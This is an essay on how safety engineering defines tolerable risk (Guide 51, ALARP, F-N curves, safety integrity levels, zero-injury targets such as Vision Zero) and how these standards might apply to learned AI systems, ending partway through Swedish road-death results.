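# Zero-Injury Standards, Acceptable Risk and the Safety Engineering of AI Systems

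## What "safe" means in engineering, and what a learned system is

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, railways, medical devices and cars from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. Some industries have adopted a zero target, a stated goal of no deaths or no injuries. Engineering standards instead define a system as safe when the remaining risk is one that society will tolerate. Many of these machines now use artificial intelligence (AI), but it is used more widely outside them, in software that writes text and code or operates a computer. Developers, regulators and critics mean different things by "AI safety".

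### Safety as tolerable risk

The engineers' definitions come from Guide 51, a short document that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft standards. The main terms below follow its third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014). The right-hand column applies them to a small delivery robot that drives along pavements, an example adapted from *Safety*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production*.

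| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A broken leg |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The robot drives too fast and its software misses a pedestrian |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How often such collisions happen and how badly they hurt people |
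| Residual risk | The risk that remains after risk reduction measures | The collisions that still happen with a speed limiter and a soft bumper |
| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that society, on its current values, accepts in a given context | The collision rate that a city will put up with |
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Residual risk no higher than that rate |

Guide 51 treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym of "tolerable risk". Engineers who work with software often use "hazard" slightly more narrowly, to mean a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. A robot that speeds past an unseen pedestrian is in a hazardous state even if nobody gets hurt.

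The probability component of risk depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm once it does. To rank hazards, engineers commonly multiply likelihood by severity. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing one person equals a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a thousand people, because both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year. The definition of risk does not require a society to tolerate the two equally.

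The definition excludes absolute safety. A product can satisfy it and still injure someone, provided that such injuries are rare or mild enough. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), stated more bluntly that "there can be no absolute safety." ISO/IEC acknowledge that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, but they call this a misunderstanding. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that buyers don't read the label as a guarantee.

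The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also says that every system carries some risk, including machines that contain AI. It cites commercial jet travel as an example of engineering at its best. The fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a passenger who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Calling something safe therefore involves both measuring its risk and deciding whether that risk is acceptable. The 1990 edition distinguished estimating risk, which it described as an empirical, scientific activity, from judging a risk acceptable, which it said depends on the society concerned. The National Academies point out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use. Some industries set numerical limits for tolerable risk.

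### Why reliability is something else

Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, over a stated time and under stated conditions. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that engineers habitually confuse reliability with safety. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product without a single breakdown while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood.

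The opposite case is a tank of flammable gas, an example Kästner borrows from Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but they also raise the pressure at which it bursts, so the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safer if it has a valve that lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous.

Checking that each part meets its specification does not help either. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines too early. The spacecraft crashed although no component had failed. In a 2020 column for *Communications of the ACM*, Leveson argued that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but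 when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

A high test score for an AI model is therefore evidence of reliability at most. It becomes evidence of safety only when someone specifies what the model is connected to and whom it could harm.

Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Her definition of safety therefore depends on a judgement of what is acceptable, as Guide 51's does, although it looks stricter and closer to a zero target.

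### How a learned system gets its behaviour

In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, and a document states what they must achieve, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. To build the pedestrian detector for a self-driving car, for example, developers collect many camera images, and people label each one with the right answer. The detector is a neural network, a long series of calculations governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds in the images and uses a formula called a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times.

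The error rarely falls to zero, and the National Academies note that even zero error would guarantee nothing about how the detector performs on new images from the road. Nobody has written the rule the finished detector uses to tell a person from a lamp post. The rule is somewhere in the detector's numbers, and researchers find it hard to extract.

This conflicts with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which presumes that engineers can specify the safety requirements of each component completely and check every design step against them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Engineers can write "identify pedestrians" as a top-level requirement and add partial specifications. For example, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest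 that if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, this property can filter out some false alarms. But engineers cannot write down every arrangement of pixels that counts as a person, and that difficulty is why developers turned to learning.

The training images do not serve as a specification, because they are a finite list of cases and a specification covers a potentially infinite set. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on pedestrian crossing data, cites an example from another automotive standard, ISO 21448, in which detection algorithms can ignore someone on a skateboard because skateboards move faster than the walkers in the training data.

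Leveson observes that no behaviour can count as a failure if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. In pedestrian detection, people can still recognise a failure afterwards, since anyone who looks at the image can see that the software missed a person. But a safety engineer needs a statement of the requirements that covers all cases in advance, and people don't have one.

### From a detector to an agent

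The detector has one job, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function. The same language model may draft a letter and explain a prescription. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjust it with further examples and rewards. The most capable such models at any time are called frontier models.

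General-purpose models lack a defined setting of use as well as a specification. For a pedestrian detector, engineers can start a list of hazards, such as missing a person or making the car brake hard in traffic for someone who isn't there. They can also state an operating domain, the conditions under which the car is designed to work, such as dry motorways by day. The National Academies find the range of use of general-purpose models much harder to characterise, because only the training or test data define it, and only implicitly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier models, adds that it is currently unclear which hazardous events an analyst should identify in such a model. The later steps of a risk assessment cannot be done without a list of hazards.

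An agent is an AI system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. It is typically a general-purpose model with access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Software passes the model's output to a tool, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. This is a modest technical change, but it may have a large effect on risk. Guide 51 counts the chance to avoid harm as part of the harm's probability, and with a chatbot much of that chance comes from the person who can read bad advice and decline to follow it. An agent's output is carried out directly, so people have less time to intervene before a mistake does damage.

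### The dispute over "AI safety"

Aircraft engineers and drug regulators know roughly what they mean by safe. For AI, a workshop of AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers in January 2023 listed several rival meanings, which Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond record in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*. A safe AI system might be one that does no harm to humans, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaces, or merely has the potential to do less in future. The first meaning sets a target of zero harm, while the others are comparisons, and a system could meet one of them and fail another.

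The confusion is partly historical. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field called AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that very advanced AI could threaten human existence. The standards committees had no part in the field's origins, and the National Academies still find minimal interaction between machine learning researchers and safety engineers.

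In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Research on algorithmic bias and loss of privacy then belongs as fully as research on bioterrorism. (Guide 51's definition of harm, which mentions injury and property damage, does not obviously cover bias or loss of privacy.) The two philosophers reject a narrower conception that reserves the field for catastrophes from future systems, partly because large and small harms share causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the contents of its training text.

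They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and that work belongs to it only if it uses that discipline's methods. This test would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to act against humans, as well as proposals to license large training runs. It would also let developers claim to be committed to safety while ignoring everything outside engineering.

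This succeeds as an argument against defining AI safety in a way that shuts out other researchers. The further claim that the broad conception would reduce harm the most is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini test it in an imagined community that already ranks every project by its expected contribution to reducing harm, and such a community would do well under any definition. They also set aside, without disputing it, the more modest view that AI developers should borrow lessons from safety engineering. Their conception defines what researchers should work on, but not when a product is safe enough to release. Somebody still has to set a tolerable level of risk to decide that.

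Some engineers object to equating safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that match human intentions and values. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, classes alignment as a system requirement, which states what people want the system to do. A safety requirement starts from the harm that the system may cause while doing it. In her example of an automated car, the system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for its next turn. A car could do this and still cut off a cyclist. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

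Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that alignment concerns a system's intent, not the hazards the system poses. They say AI companies that address intent instead of hazards can claim safety without any publicly agreed limit on risk.

An alignment researcher could answer that human values include not hitting cyclists, so a fully aligned car would meet both requirements. Khlaaf anticipates this argument and replies that complex systems built to well-meant specifications still produce hazards that nobody explored, so risk assessment remains necessary however good the intent. The Mars Polar Lander is an example. But the objection supports a weaker conclusion than the one Khlaaf and West draw. A system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend is a potential source of harm, which makes it a hazard in Guide 51's terms, and work to prevent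 it is a form of risk reduction.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) takes roughly this approach, treating misalignment as acceptable only when the residual risk of harm is limited and justified and the assessment stays open to revision. It is not enough for a developer to have applied every available measure. On this account, alignment is one means to safety, and the remaining risk still has to be assessed, as it does in engineering.

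A harder disagreement is over whether anyone can assess safety without a specific use in mind. Khlaaf and West hold that nobody can assess "general" safety, just as aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and never a generic vehicle. The Ariane software, which worked on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5, shows why context matters. But developers do release general-purpose models, and somebody has to decide on each release before anyone knows all the uses.

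The word "security" adds to the confusion. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, gives the usual engineering distinction, in which safety is about whether a system will harm its surroundings and security is about whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. Misuse doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a criminal can use a model to write malicious code against other people while leaving the model intact. Guide 51 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, by users of any type. The definition neither mentions nor excludes deliberate crime.

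The two candidate standards for systems that learn their behaviour from data are a zero target, which aims for no harm, and the engineers' standard of tolerable residual risk. Can either be applied to these systems, and is the answer the same for a pedestrian detector, which has a single task, as for a frontier model whose failure or misuse could be catastrophic?

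## How engineers decide that a risk is acceptable

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk a society accepts, but gives no procedure for finding that level. The need for such a procedure became urgent in the 1960s with nuclear power. A reactor accident could kill people who had never agreed to live near a reactor, and the industry was too young to have much of an accident record.

### Inferring accepted risk from behaviour

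In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths through trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates from cars, aircraft and mines show what people accept, and a new technology with the same benefit should have a death rate no higher than these. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used this figure as a benchmark for nuclear plants.

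Chauncey Starr measured an activity's risk in deaths per person per hour and its benefit in dollars. He took the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing, to be what people spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one, such as relying on mains electricity, to be what it added to their income. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. They also seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease. The accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

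Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that most of these patterns did not hold. The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the mine. But most of a wage pays for the work itself, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, risk rose in simple proportion to the extra pay. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was the 1.8th power of the benefit. Starr's curve for involuntary activities had only four points, and he had placed one, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. Without that point, the best fit was the sixth power of the benefit. The voluntary and involuntary curves now crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them.

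A single assumption could change the estimated benefit of a technology about tenfold. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, the income he thought would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utilities industry instead and got about $100.

Starr had hedged his results, and Otway and Cohen were partly complaining about readers who treated those results as laws. But they also objected to the method itself. An accident record shows the risk people ran, which may differ from the risk they believed they were running. It also doesn't show whether they had an alternative.

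In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high and saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit, although they considered higher levels of risk acceptable for activities with greater benefits. If Starr was right, they should have found existing risks about right and the riskier activities more beneficial.

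The respondents also rated the risks on nine qualities, such as whether people take them by choice. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in these ratings, roughly how new and poorly understood a risk is and how deadly and dreaded it is. Both helped to predict how much risk the respondents would accept for a given benefit. The risk from a driverless car is new, poorly understood and, for a pedestrian, involuntary, so based on these findings people would probably want a driverless car to be safer than an equally useful ordinary car.

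Surveys also have weaknesses. Seventy-six members of one organisation are not a representative sample of society, and respondents can ask for a safer car without having to pay for it.

### Weighing each safeguard against its cost

Under British law, employers must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that takes cost into account. It comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can omit a precaution only by proving that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Employers must therefore still take a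 precaution whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, set numerical limits for this rule. It first worked them out for nuclear power stations, then published them for industry in general in 2001.

| Yearly risk of death for one person | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
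| Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable; HSE does not normally ask for more, although the legal duty continues |

The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because other people impose the risk on the public, whereas workers have some choice and get paid. Starr drew a similar distinction between involuntary and voluntary risk, but his factor was 1,000.

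One in a million is a common limit elsewhere too. Econlib traces it to the US Food and Drug Administration, which wanted a number that was practically zero, and points out that each of us has about that chance of dying in any given hour. American regulators usually apply the figure to a lifetime of exposure, while HSE applies it to a single year, so the American limit is about seventy times stricter.

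In the middle band, whether a safeguard is required depends on how far its cost may exceed its benefit. Suppose a safeguard would cost a factory £1 million a year and prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one death every ten years on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British analysts use, the benefit is £200,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard because it costs five times its benefit. ALARP requires it if gross disproportion begins at a factor of 10, but not if it begins at 2.

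HSE has never set a fixed value for the factor. The public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s heard figures of about 2 where the risk to the public was low and 10 where it was high. On those figures, a safeguard that was compulsory at a dangerous plant could be optional at a safer one.

Economists reach figures like the £2 million by working out what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, or demand for accepting a small increase, and scaling it up. The result is not the price of any particular person's life. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* uses American wages as an example. Workers who face a one-in-100,000 yearly risk of a fatal accident earn about $61 a year more as a result. A hundred thousand such workers would together receive an extra $6.1 million a year, and on average one of them would die each year, so the value of preventing one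 death is $6.1 million. But wages also depend on other things. Otway and Cohen noticed that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, although the small ones had higher accident rates.

ALARP also requires an estimate of how many deaths a safeguard will prevent. Engineers can estimate this for a crash barrier from records of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable estimate for an extra round of safety training for a language model. Without such estimates, HSE relies mainly on established good practice, meaning the precautions that competent firms already take. This works well for scaffolding, but frontier models change too quickly for good practice to become established.

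### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE's bands concern individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies. Khlaaf and West distinguish it from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. A chemical plant might have 10,000 neighbours, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it. That could mean one death about every hundred years, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that all 10,000 die together. The individual risk is the same in both cases and would fall in HSE's "broadly acceptable" band.

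Engineers show the difference on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. To draw the curve, an analyst lists the possible accidents, estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill, and adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the plant passes if its whole curve stays below the limit.

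The slope of the limit depends on how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. If the limit is F = k/N, where k is a constant, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 1,000 times rarer than an accident that kills one. If it is F = k/N², the larger accident must be a million times rarer.

The Netherlands has used the steeper limit as a guide for hazardous plants, with k set at 0.001. That allows an accident with 50 or more deaths at most once in 2.5 million years. HSE treats such an accident as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, which is 500 times the Dutch frequency. The two limits have different legal roles, since HSE's is an outer limit and a plant below it must still satisfy ALARP.

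Judging plants by an F-N curve can also give odd results, because a plant that fails can have a lower expected death toll than one that passes. Suppose the limit is F = 0.001/N, and the only possible accident at plant A kills ten people, with a yearly frequency of 1.1 in 10,000. Plant A fails because the limit for ten deaths is 1 in 10,000. Its expected toll is 0.0011 deaths a year. Plant B passes because it stays just below the limit for every number of deaths up to 1,000, but its expected toll is about 0.0075 deaths a year, nearly seven times as high.

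Analysts have the least data on the largest accidents, which are at the right-hand end of the curve. Any catastrophe from a frontier model would belong there.

### Turning a limit into a failure rate

The designer of a shutdown valve needs to know how often the valve may fail, which a limit on deaths doesn't specify. Functional safety standards connect the two with safety integrity levels (SILs). Khlaaf and West give the levels for safety functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown.

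| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose that without a shutdown system, the pressure in a chemical vessel would reach bursting point once every ten years, and that the tolerable rate is one burst in 50,000 years. The shutdown system has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4. Higher levels typically involve more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter constraints on design and operation.

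A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one safety function, not to a whole product. Calculating it also starts from a tolerable rate that someone has to supply.

Engineers can measure the rates at which hardware parts wear out, but a programming error causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur. So for software, the standards prescribe development and testing methods at each level instead of a measured failure rate. Many of those methods depend on the kind of specification that a pedestrian detector doesn't have.

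In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure, which usually means the loss of the aircraft and many or all of the people in it, must be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this number on a rough calculation from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited serious accidents from all system failures combined to one in ten million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

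The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each failure condition. An aircraft with 100 such conditions that only just met the limit for each would have a catastrophic system failure about once in ten million flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

### At least as safe as what it replaces

The aviation limit was partly a comparison with existing aircraft, since it started from their safety record. French railways make the comparison explicit through a rule known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones.

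Other rules compare a technology with the ordinary risks of life, as Starr did with disease. A German criterion, minimum endogenous mortality, is based on the death rate of children aged five to fifteen, the age group least likely to die. That rate is assumed to be about 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new technical system may add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face.

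A regulator that compares a new system's risk with the existing level doesn't have to announce an acceptable number of deaths, but the existing level may be high. About 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads, and about as many would keep dying if new vehicles were only as safe as today's.

European law on automated driving compares the car with a human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that two regulations treat safety as relative, with some risk tolerable, rather than as the absence of all risk. These are UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers more fully automated ones. Both require a car to be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that its overall risk must be no higher than that of "a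 competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UN regulation also refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which implies that others will still happen. Neither text defines "risk" or "safety" on its own. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly refers to careful and competent human drivers.

Nolte and colleagues think an absolute notion of safety would be unworkable on the road. Developers can't foresee every situation, and a car cautious enough to avoid nearly all risk is of little use as transport. A law based on absolute safety would leave developers unsure how to balance safety against mobility, and might keep the cars off the road. But dictionaries and some legal writing lean towards the absolute notion.

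Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) found, in *Managing Inherent Risk*, that some military standards define safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death or injury, with no mention of tolerable risk. In practice, the same standards manage risk down to a tolerable level, and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is central to one of them, the British Defence Standard 00-56.

The words "competently and carefully" set a higher standard than average human driving. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a self-driving car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. But the higher standard is harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

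Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a baseline, at least for the military systems they discuss. They note that the classic work on risk, including Starr's, did not compare machines with human error, because no amount of human labour could replace something like a nuclear reactor. In their view, whether people used to do the system's task is irrelevant to a safety analysis. They add that AI's failures differ from human ones and are hard to predict, so AI should meet the same risk limits as other safety-critical technology.

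Braun and colleagues use Koopman and Widen's term "risk subsidy" for a related problem, in which a system can reduce risk overall and still behave unacceptably under specific conditions. For example, driverless cars might save so many lives by preventing drunk-driving crashes that their overall safety record would look good even if they regularly failed to stop for people in wheelchairs.

These are good reasons to add other tests to average human performance, but weaker reasons to drop it. If people now do a dangerous job badly, keeping out a machine that does it better also leads to deaths, and estimating how many requires comparing the two. A regulator can require a self-driving car to be at least as safe overall as a careful driver and also limit the risk to each group of road users.

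The human baseline is less useful for a system that works on a scale no person could. A doctor's mistake affects that doctor's patients, but a model with the same error rate may make the same mistake in thousands of hospitals on the same day.

### "Safe" in the benzene case

American courts have had to decide whether the word "safe" in a law allows any risk. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA reasoned that since nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry. The agency did not estimate how many workers the lower limit would save.

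The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit in 1980, in Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute. Although Congress has occasionally written laws that require zero risk, Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He observed that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA had to show that workers faced a "significant" risk before it could tighten the limit.

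Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contains benzene. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to find the line between them. OSHA then estimated the risk and in 1987 again issued the limit of one part per million.

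The ruling did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court held that once a risk is significant, the same law requires OSHA to reduce it as far as feasible. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, therefore treats safe, feasible and cost-justified precaution as three standards. ALARP lies between feasible and cost-justified precaution because it considers cost but gives extra weight to safety.

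### Who bears the risk, and who decides

A yearly risk of one in 10,000 might fall on a test driver who is paid to take it, or on a child who lives beside the test route. HSE's separate limits for workers and the public partly account for this difference, but a total of expected deaths does not. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across everyone, so enough small gains for some people can outweigh someone else's death. Keating objects that this disregards the separateness of persons. People may reasonably accept a risk for their own benefit, but it doesn't follow that others may impose the same risk on them for someone else's benefit.

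Braun and colleagues give the example of an air-defence battery placed near a city to protect it. Even when the battery works as intended, debris from the missiles may fall on the people below. Under the American military standard, the authority that buys the system accepts the remaining risk, though it may have no one living where the debris falls. Braun and colleagues stress that a system can meet a technical criterion and still lack public acceptance, which also depends on people's attitudes and how they perceive the risk, so they prefer the word "tolerable" to "acceptable".

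Khlaaf and West report that Starr gave the two jobs distinguished in Guide 51's first edition to different people. In a democracy, experts only estimate the risk, and society decides whether to accept it. Starr considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts also made that decision. He thought the choice of how to count harm also depended on social values. On what he called an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, and he observed that democracies mix this scale with a societal one. Khlaaf and West apply the argument to AI companies, which they accuse of deciding the acceptable level of risk themselves.

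*Risk Within Reason* is more critical of society's judgement. It argues that society overreacts to improbable but striking dangers, such as traces of carcinogens or terrorism, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while it does too little about the risks from cars and diet. If that is right, public money may be spent where it saves fewer lives than it could elsewhere. But some of what looks like overreaction may be a considered preference. Fischhoff's respondents cared about more than the number of deaths, and a more accurate count of deaths wouldn't show that they were wrong to do so.

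Starr's division also assumes that experts can measure risk without making choices that belong to society, which is hard to do. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per ton of coal but rose per miner. An analyst who reports only deaths per ton leaves out the figure that matters most to the miners.

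## Zero-injury targets and what they have achieved

Under ALARP, as under the comparison with a careful human driver, a regulator will accept some deaths. Many companies and governments accept none and state their goal as zero. British building firms alone use the slogans "zero harm", "mission zero", "target zero" and "beyond zero". How a company works depends much more on what it means by zero than on which slogan it chooses.

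Zero can be an organisation's long-term aim, often with no deadline. It can also be a target, where managers count injuries and reward or punish people for the result. Or it can be a condition of approval that keeps a product off the market unless a particular risk is absent.

| Meaning of zero | Example | What follows if someone is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term aim | Sweden's road safety policy | Traffic continues, and the people who design roads and cars look for a change that would have prevented the injury |
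| Counted target | A bonus for a year without injuries | The firm misses its target and staff lose the bonus |
| Condition of approval | The US ban on food additives that cause cancer | The product is illegal, and evidence of harm in animals is enough |

### The case for zero

Emmit Nelson, who chaired an American construction industry task force on zero accidents, made the best-known argument for zero-injury targets in 1996. He imagined a company of 100 people in which five had been hurt badly enough to miss work in the past year. The owner sets a goal of two for the next year, and everyone seems pleased. Nelson argued that until those two injuries happen, all 100 people think it is acceptable, as far as the goal is concerned, for them to be injured.

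An owner who sets a target of two serious injuries has announced that the year will count as a success if two people get badly hurt, even if workers take the number as a forecast and not as permission. Nelson's argument is about how employees understand a goal, so it doesn't depend on zero being achievable.

When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa, the American aluminium company, in 1987, he told investors that he intended to go for zero injuries. Within months a worker in Arizona died while trying to clear a jammed machine, and O'Neill told the managers that they had killed him. He required the head of each business unit to report every injury to him within 24 hours, with a plan to stop it from happening again. To meet that deadline, the unit heads needed to hear from the factory floor quickly.

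Alcoa's rate of injuries that kept someone off work for a day or more fell from 1.86 per 100 workers a year in 1987 to about 0.2 in 2000. The rate for American private industry as a whole fell much less, from 3.0 in 1992 to 1.8 in 2000. A company can lower this rate by giving injured people light duties instead of sending them home, so the figures may overstate the improvement, but light duties are unlikely to explain a fall of almost 90%.

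O'Neill combined a long-term aim with an injury count, and he was strict about honest reporting. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive after fumes made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. The executive had dealt with the fumes but had not reported them to headquarters.

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road safety policy, in 1997. The policy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries in road traffic, with no deadline. It doesn't cover minor injuries or vehicle damage. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) write in *The Vision Zero Handbook* that the movement regards every severe crash as an avoidable failure. Two of the book's editors, Claes Tingvall and Matts-Åke Belin, worked on the policy for the Swedish road authorities.

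Before Vision Zero, accident investigators attributed about 95% of crashes to the behaviour of road users, so governments relied on education and policing. The Swedish planners replied that a crash has many causes and that it is most useful to identify the one that is easiest to change. When a drunk driver kills someone, the driver's decision to drive is a cause, but so is the manufacturer's decision to sell a car without an alcohol interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Because people will go on making mistakes, the planners gave the main responsibility to those who design roads and vehicles, though drivers still have to obey the rules.

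This led Sweden to make choices that a policy of preventing crashes would have ruled out, such as building roundabouts. Roundabouts tend to have more collisions than crossroads with traffic lights, but they happen at lower speeds and kill fewer people.

Other organisations have adopted zero with the opposite view of who is to blame. The chief executive of Bechtel, a large American construction company, said that accidents happen primarily because of someone's unsafe behaviour and that correcting the behaviour was the only way to reach zero. The American construction programme that promoted zero injuries in the 1990s included drug tests, and a worker who failed one had to leave the site for 60 days. (Bechtel also authorised every employee to stop work that looked unsafe.)

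### Results in Sweden and London

Road deaths in Sweden fell by 59%, from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. In 2025, 203 people died, the fewest since the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). Deaths per inhabitant have fallen by 71% since 2000. The statistics have systematically excluded suicides since 2010, which makes the long-term fall look slightly larger than it was.

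Most of the progress came before 2020. There were 204 deaths that year, when the pandemic reduced traffic. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2024* (2025) reports 229 deaths in 2023 and 213 in 2024.

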